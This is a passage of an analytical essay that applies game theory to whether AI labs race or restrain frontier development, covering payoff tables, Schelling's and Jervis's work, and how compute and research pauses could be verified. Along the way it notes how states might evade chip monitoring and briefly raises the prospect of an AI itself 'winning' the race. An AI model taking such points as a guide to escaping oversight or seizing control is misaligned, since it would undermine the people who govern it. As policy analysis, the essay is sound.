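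Berkowitz reports that on the night of 12 September David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier development without waiting for the government. Otherwise, Sacks said, their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their own favour. But a lab could refuse and still be sincere. If only one of the two slowed down, it would get S, which a player in an assurance game avoids. If both did, they would still have to worry about Google, Musk's company and China. Agreeing on a pace might also break competition law, and Amodei had asked for government support for that kind of coordination.

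A critic whom Willison (2026) quoted in June proposed a test that applies only to the leading lab. The lab with the best model would stop using it for frontier research, while everyone else could keep using it. The critic says that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, and no lab would gain a dangerous amount of power. This works only if each new leader follows the same rule, since otherwise the first lab to overtake the leader would keep going. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very small version of this proposal, but it doesn't include giving everyone else access.

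Amodei answers the charge of cheap talk by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is true in some cases but not others, and that outside pressure sometimes left the company little choice. The details of Amodei's legislative proposal count somewhat against the incumbency charge. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with the rules to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted comfortable rules would be more likely to ask for the opposite.

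He also argues that responsible behaviour puts a company at less of a disadvantage than people assume. He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If restraint attracts staff and customers, S is higher than it looks and a lab can sustain more restraint alone. Amodei calls this a race to the top. But he admits that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

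A lab that wants to lead so that others will copy it has a reason to stay ahead even of cautious rivals, which raises T. That reason is weaker if those rivals have already adopted the practices the lab wants copied. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, though Amodei himself says a company in second place can still get others to improve.

### Whose preferences are the lab's

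A lab's executives, employees and investors can rank the four outcomes differently, but this analysis treats each lab as one player with one ranking.

Executives make most of the announcements, so nearly all the evidence is about them. Their personal reasons for wanting to win or to avoid a disaster may not match their company's interests.

The July statement is the best evidence about employees, but its signatories chose to sign and may not represent their colleagues. A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom withheld their names. Employees also disagree about the risk. Lotz mentions reporting that some Anthropic staff expect humanity to safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, a view that others strongly contest and that Amodei has rejected. Someone who holds this view will see less danger in building such a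 system first.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry in September. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reports that he described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe that no rival will be as responsible as they are. That belief is a reason to race only while a less responsible rival is racing, so it supports P > S but not T > R. Resignations like Coxon's also change the group whose preferences we are trying to measure, since those who most want to stop may leave first.

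Altman apparently thinks investors make caution harder. He said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. But when Anthropic, which had just gone public, announced its delay, its shares rose by about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If investors had thought the delay would cost the company dearly, the price should have fallen. On the same morning, though, they learned that Amodei was proposing a law to slow down his competitors too, so we can't tell from one morning's price how they judged the delay alone.

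When these groups share power, the lab may have no consistent ranking at all. Suppose that three groups with equal votes have these preferences:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Restraint by all (R) | Racing alone (T) | Race by all (P) |
| Investors | Racing alone (T) | Race by all (P) | Restraint by all (R) |
| Employees | Race by all (P) | Restraint by all (R) | Racing alone (T) |

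The employees in this example think delay causes deaths, but they are even more afraid of one company having sole control. A majority prefers R to T, a majority prefers T to P, and a majority prefers P to R. The lab would therefore pass the test for an assurance game if its members voted on whether to break away from restrained rivals, but it would not support a joint slowdown if they voted on that instead.

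## Racing out of distrust, and what would stop it

Even if a lab's executives, investors and employees would all rather see every lab hold back than race alone, the lab may still have good reason to race, because it must choose without being sure what its rivals will do. In an assurance game, the belief threshold p* is how sure the lab must be that its rivals will hold back before holding back becomes its better choice.

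Take the payoff model used earlier, in which winning is worth 1, losing −1, a disaster −9 and mutual restraint 0. Here P − S = 1 − q and R − T = 10q − 1, so the threshold is

p* = (1 − q)W / (q|D|) = (1 − q) / 9q.

This short form works only when losing is as bad as winning is good. The last two columns of the table give a lab's average payoff if it thinks its rival is as likely to race as to hold back.

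| q | T | P | S | Belief threshold p* | Holding back at even odds | Racing at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | −0.10 | −0.99 | −1.88 | 90% | −0.94 | −0.55 |
| 0.15 | −0.50 | −1.35 | −2.20 | 63% | −1.10 | −0.93 |
| 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | 44% | −1.30 | −1.40 |
| 0.30 | −2.00 | −2.70 | −3.40 | 26% | −1.70 | −2.35 |

In all four rows, a lab that was certain its rival would hold back would do the same. But if the rival is equally likely to race or hold back, the lab does better by racing in the first two rows, and this remains true until q reaches 2/11, or about 0.18. Between 0.10 and 0.18, racing is the safer choice but not the dominant one.

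The race is then risk dominant, like war in Moehler's example, although both labs prefer mutual restraint. For each equilibrium, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced the term, multiplied together what each player would lose by being the only one to leave it. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. At q = 0.15, a lab loses 0.85 by being the only one to leave a race and 0.5 by being the only one to break mutual restraint, so the products are about 0.72 for the race and 0.25 for mutual restraint. When both players have the same payoffs, this test gives the same answer as assuming even odds on what the other player will do.

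Labs know a good deal about one another, so they don't have to assume even odds. At q = 0.15, a lab that is 80% sure its only rival will hold back should hold back too. Restraint is harder to justify with several rivals. If a lab has five rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 59%, so the lab should race if a single racer is enough to make restraint a mistake.

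### Schelling's burglar and Jervis's security dilemma

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether a small fear of attack could grow because each side also fears the other's fear. The paper became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In the later edition, Schelling (1980) begins the chapter with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

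Schelling gives peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack h, being surprised −h, and simultaneous attack 0. If h is between 0 and 1, this is an assurance game. He also gives each player a known chance of attacking when he shouldn't, whether through irrationality, by accident, or because he actually prefers to attack. A player should attack if the other's chance of doing this is above 1 − h. This is the belief threshold test with p* = h.

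Schelling found that the fears don't multiply between two calculating players, though he had expected them to. If both chances are below the limit, neither player attacks on purpose, and both know it. If even one is above the limit, both attack. With the lab payoffs, the limit is 37% at q = 0.15 and 10% at q = 0.11. Two labs that each have a 20% chance of racing regardless could therefore hold back in the first case but would both race in the second. This assumes, as Schelling does, that players choose the outcome they both like best whenever it is safe enough. Labs that chose by risk dominance would race in both cases.

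Schelling also shows how fear can make an assurance game look like a prisoner's dilemma. He sets h = 0.5, gives each side an 80% chance of attacking irrationally, and includes those chances in the payoffs. Choosing to attack an opponent who chooses peace is then worth 0.1, both choosing peace 0.04, both choosing to attack 0, and choosing peace against an opponent who chooses to attack −0.1. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, yet each player would still prefer peace if the other were certain to keep it. An analyst who includes distrust in the payoffs can therefore find a prisoner's dilemma between two players who need only reassurance.

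Fears do multiply if they make a player more likely to attack by mistake. A frightened householder is more likely to pull the trigger, which frightens the burglar. A warning system can have the same effect even if nobody panics. A country that fears attack more will accept weaker evidence that one is coming, which makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm and gives its enemy more to fear. Something similar could happen to labs that watch for secret training runs through leaks, hiring and chip purchases. A worried lab might speed up because of a false rumour, and its rivals would see only that it had sped up.

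The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes a related problem, which is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but any navy that could do so could also threaten other countries' trade and colonies. Likewise, a lab might buy extra computing power so it could respond if a rival broke an agreement, but the same computing power would help it break the agreement first.

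Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited, which corresponds to the gap between S and the other payoffs, drives the security dilemma more than anything else. States that can survive being cheated don't have to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. They can wait to see what the other side does, which makes simultaneous choices more like choices made in turn. A lab can also wait, unless it expects its rival's lead to be permanent.

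Even perfect knowledge of a rival's present aims would not remove the fear entirely. Jervis notes that leaders change their minds or lose power, and cannot bind their successors. A lab can likewise replace its chief executive or run short of money.

### What a penalty must do, and what information can do

At q = 0.05, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance can't help them. Racing alone is worth 0.5 and mutual restraint 0, so a penalty for racing has to be larger than T − R = 0.5. The table shows the effect of a penalty that a racer always pays.

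| Penalty | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Racing is dominant |
| 0.6 | −0.10 | 0 | −1.05 | −1.40 | Assurance game, p* = 78% |
| 0.8 | −0.30 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.40 | Assurance game, p* = 33% |
| 1.0 | −0.50 | 0 | −1.45 | −1.40 | Restraint is dominant |

A penalty just above 0.5 makes mutual restraint possible, but a lab must still trust its rival to hold back. Only a penalty above P − S = 0.95 would make the lab hold back whatever it expected its rival to do.

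If the authorities catch only a quarter of racers, a fine has to exceed 2, twice the value of winning, for its expected cost to be above 0.5. A company may be unable to pay that much. A lab that had won control of superintelligence might also be impossible to punish, so the authorities would have to penalize it before it won, for example by shutting down its training run.

In an assurance game, good enough information can replace the penalty. Suppose a lab thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back. At q = 0.20, the lab would hold back without an inspection. At q = 0.15, it would hold back if an inspector who never accuses an innocent lab reported that the rival was clean, provided the inspector catches at least 41% of secret racers. At q = 0.11, the inspector would have to catch about 89%. At q = 0.05, even a perfect inspector would change nothing unless somebody acted on the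 findings.

If rivals do act on them, inspection can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In one variation, Schelling makes victory worth more than peace. If victory is worth 1.5 and peace 1, a surprise attack that always succeeds is the best choice. But if it succeeds only half the time and otherwise leads to a fight worth 0, the attack is worth 0.75 on average, so peace is better.

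A player can therefore gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise the other. Schelling compares this to two distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. A lab does much the same when it pays for inspectors to watch its own training runs.

### Checking that others are holding back

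When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know whether he would, because China might not. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes his answer to argue for better verification. His worry about what China would do fits an assurance game, though he didn't say what he would do if he were sure China would pause.

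Most proposals for checking restraint are about states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check large-scale AI work, meaning the use of thousands of advanced chips for months:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
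- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the chip-based methods until much more research is done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade them.

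Inspectors also have to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and conclude that hidden chips are the weak point. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them, but existing ones are harder. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, because it needs conspicuous cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If a state actively hides its chips, they can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Their satellite estimate rests on a single study that used public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

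Large training runs are much easier to check than research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would still need more chips eventually. But an agreement that allowed small experiments could leave a cheater well prepared for a sudden large run.

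Scher lists 28 measures, some of which prevent violations rather than detect them. The list includes rewards for whistleblowers and full-time auditors inside AI companies, like the inspectors the US has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. Whistleblowing will become less useful as AI takes over research, because secret projects will involve fewer people who could report them. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of these measures for political repression.

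If states don't trust chip monitoring, *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that they could switch off their chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. This is reliable, but it gives up the income from existing AI systems, which lowers R, the payoff from mutual restraint. At q = 0.11, R is only 0.10 higher than the payoff from racing alone. If the shutdown lowers R by more than that, and a lab that races in secret avoids the loss, racing alone becomes better than mutual restraint and the assurance game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma.

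In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies how much inspection is enough when two states pause. He assumes a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3.2 for a successful secret advance, 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. If inspectors catch a secret advance in time, the rival starts racing again and the cheat gets 1 instead of 3.2. Restraint therefore has the higher expected payoff if inspectors catch at least 32% of secret advances in time. The rest would still succeed, so a state that can't risk even one breakout needs far better inspection.

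The time available to respond also shrinks during the pause, because both states keep adding computing power. In Gan's example, a state that is six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader when the pause begins, but only 5.7 months two years later. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, which costs more, and after 18.9 months the agreement is no longer worth the expense. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these figures aren't forecasts. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout.

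Two states that are nearly level would have even less time to respond. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that a close race is a reason to cooperate, because each side is then more likely to lose. They compare the situation to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start might want to run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race. Both claims can be true, because a close race makes mutual restraint more attractive relative to mutual racing but also makes secret racing harder to respond to in time.

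Goldstein and Salib propose a joint US-Chinese frontier AI lab, with enough transparency to show that neither country is secretly running a better one. Their precedent is New START, a treaty under which the US and Russia checked each other's nuclear forces. Those checks broke down during the war in Ukraine, so political conflict can end a verification system even when it works technically.

Labs in the same country can more easily find out whether their rivals are racing, because their government can demand records and enter buildings, and staff often move between labs. Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators employee-like access could also reassure rivals, but only if the evaluators may tell them how fast the company is moving. If evaluators reported only on the safety of finished models, rivals would still not know this.

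### How much of Hobbes's case for an enforcer remains

Hobbes's case for a powerful enforcer is strongest if labs meet the greed condition, because someone then has to deter them from racing. Fines or control of chips could do this, and in Gan's model the rivals' own response does.

If labs race only out of fear, the enforcer needs less force. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that in the natural condition any reasonable suspicion voids an agreement based on mutual trust, but that a common power able to compel both sides removes this ground for suspicion. The sovereign's main role here is to assure each side that the other will comply. An inspector trusted by every lab could provide some of that assurance without the power to punish anyone.

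An enforcer could also reduce the harm of misplaced trust. Jervis describes a proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He assumes that most would stay if the others did, but that nobody wanted to be last in a mass exodus. By making it safe to wait, the guarantee would have given people less reason to leave. Similarly, a government could promise that if one lab cheated, the labs that held back would get access to whatever it had built. If this raised S by 0.5 at q = 0.11, the belief threshold would fall from 90% to 80%.

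Inspection alone is enough only if every important player would hold back once reassured. If one lab would race regardless, inspection would confirm the others' fears. An enforcer that can stop this lab gives the rest a reason to trust one another, as Hobbes's sovereign does for modest people. Stopping even the least cautious lab may take far less than the unlimited power Hobbes wanted.

### Whether calling it a prisoner's dilemma feeds the race

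In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it can discourage cooperation and help start a real race. Katja Grace objected to the arms-race comparison in *Time* in 2023, partly because the winner could be the AI itself, in which case hurrying is a losing move. Neither piece was only about the prisoner's dilemma, but calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma adds the claim that the other side will race even if you don't.

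If labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, telling them so shouldn't change what they do, since racing is already their best choice. But in an assurance game, the same claim can make them race. At q = 0.15, a lab that is 70% sure its rival will hold back does the same. If its confidence falls to 60% because enough experts say that racing is every lab's dominant strategy, it races. Jervis describes the same process in the stag hunt. When a hunter voices doubts about the others, they are more likely to expect him to leave, and so more likely to leave themselves.

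The label can also stop people from considering restraint at all. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo considers what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favours building. It never mentions the case where neither builds. The argument that "others will build it anyway" also leaves out the possibility that nobody builds.

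Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* (2015) makes the most ambitious historical case that such models affect policy. She argues that Schelling believed both superpowers wanted peaceful coexistence, but still chose the prisoner's dilemma as the best model of nuclear security because neither could be sure of the other's intentions. In her view, this made it seem normal for a country that wanted only security to seek dominance. She connects this thinking to Jimmy Carter's 1980 decision to prepare the US to fight and win a long nuclear war, although he had come to office hoping for disarmament.

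Her account shows how a model could have shaped policy, but the model's influence is hard to separate from other causes. She traces much of Carter's change to the doctrine of James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, and discusses another historian, Brian Auten, who thinks Carter's team simply learned from events.

Experiments give more direct evidence that names matter. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had students play a prisoner's dilemma for small sums of money. About two-thirds cooperated at first when the experimenters called it the Community Game, compared with about a third when they called it the Wall Street Game. This makes it plausible that talk of a race affects labs. But labs have far more at stake than those students and know far more about one another, so the effect could be very different in size.

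Treating a rival as afraid rather than greedy is dangerous if the rival really does meet the greed condition. Jervis thinks British leaders in the 1930s were too ready to see Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances, partly because of how they understood the First World War. They tried to reassure a man who wanted conquest. A lab or government that assumes its rivals are only afraid could make the same mistake.
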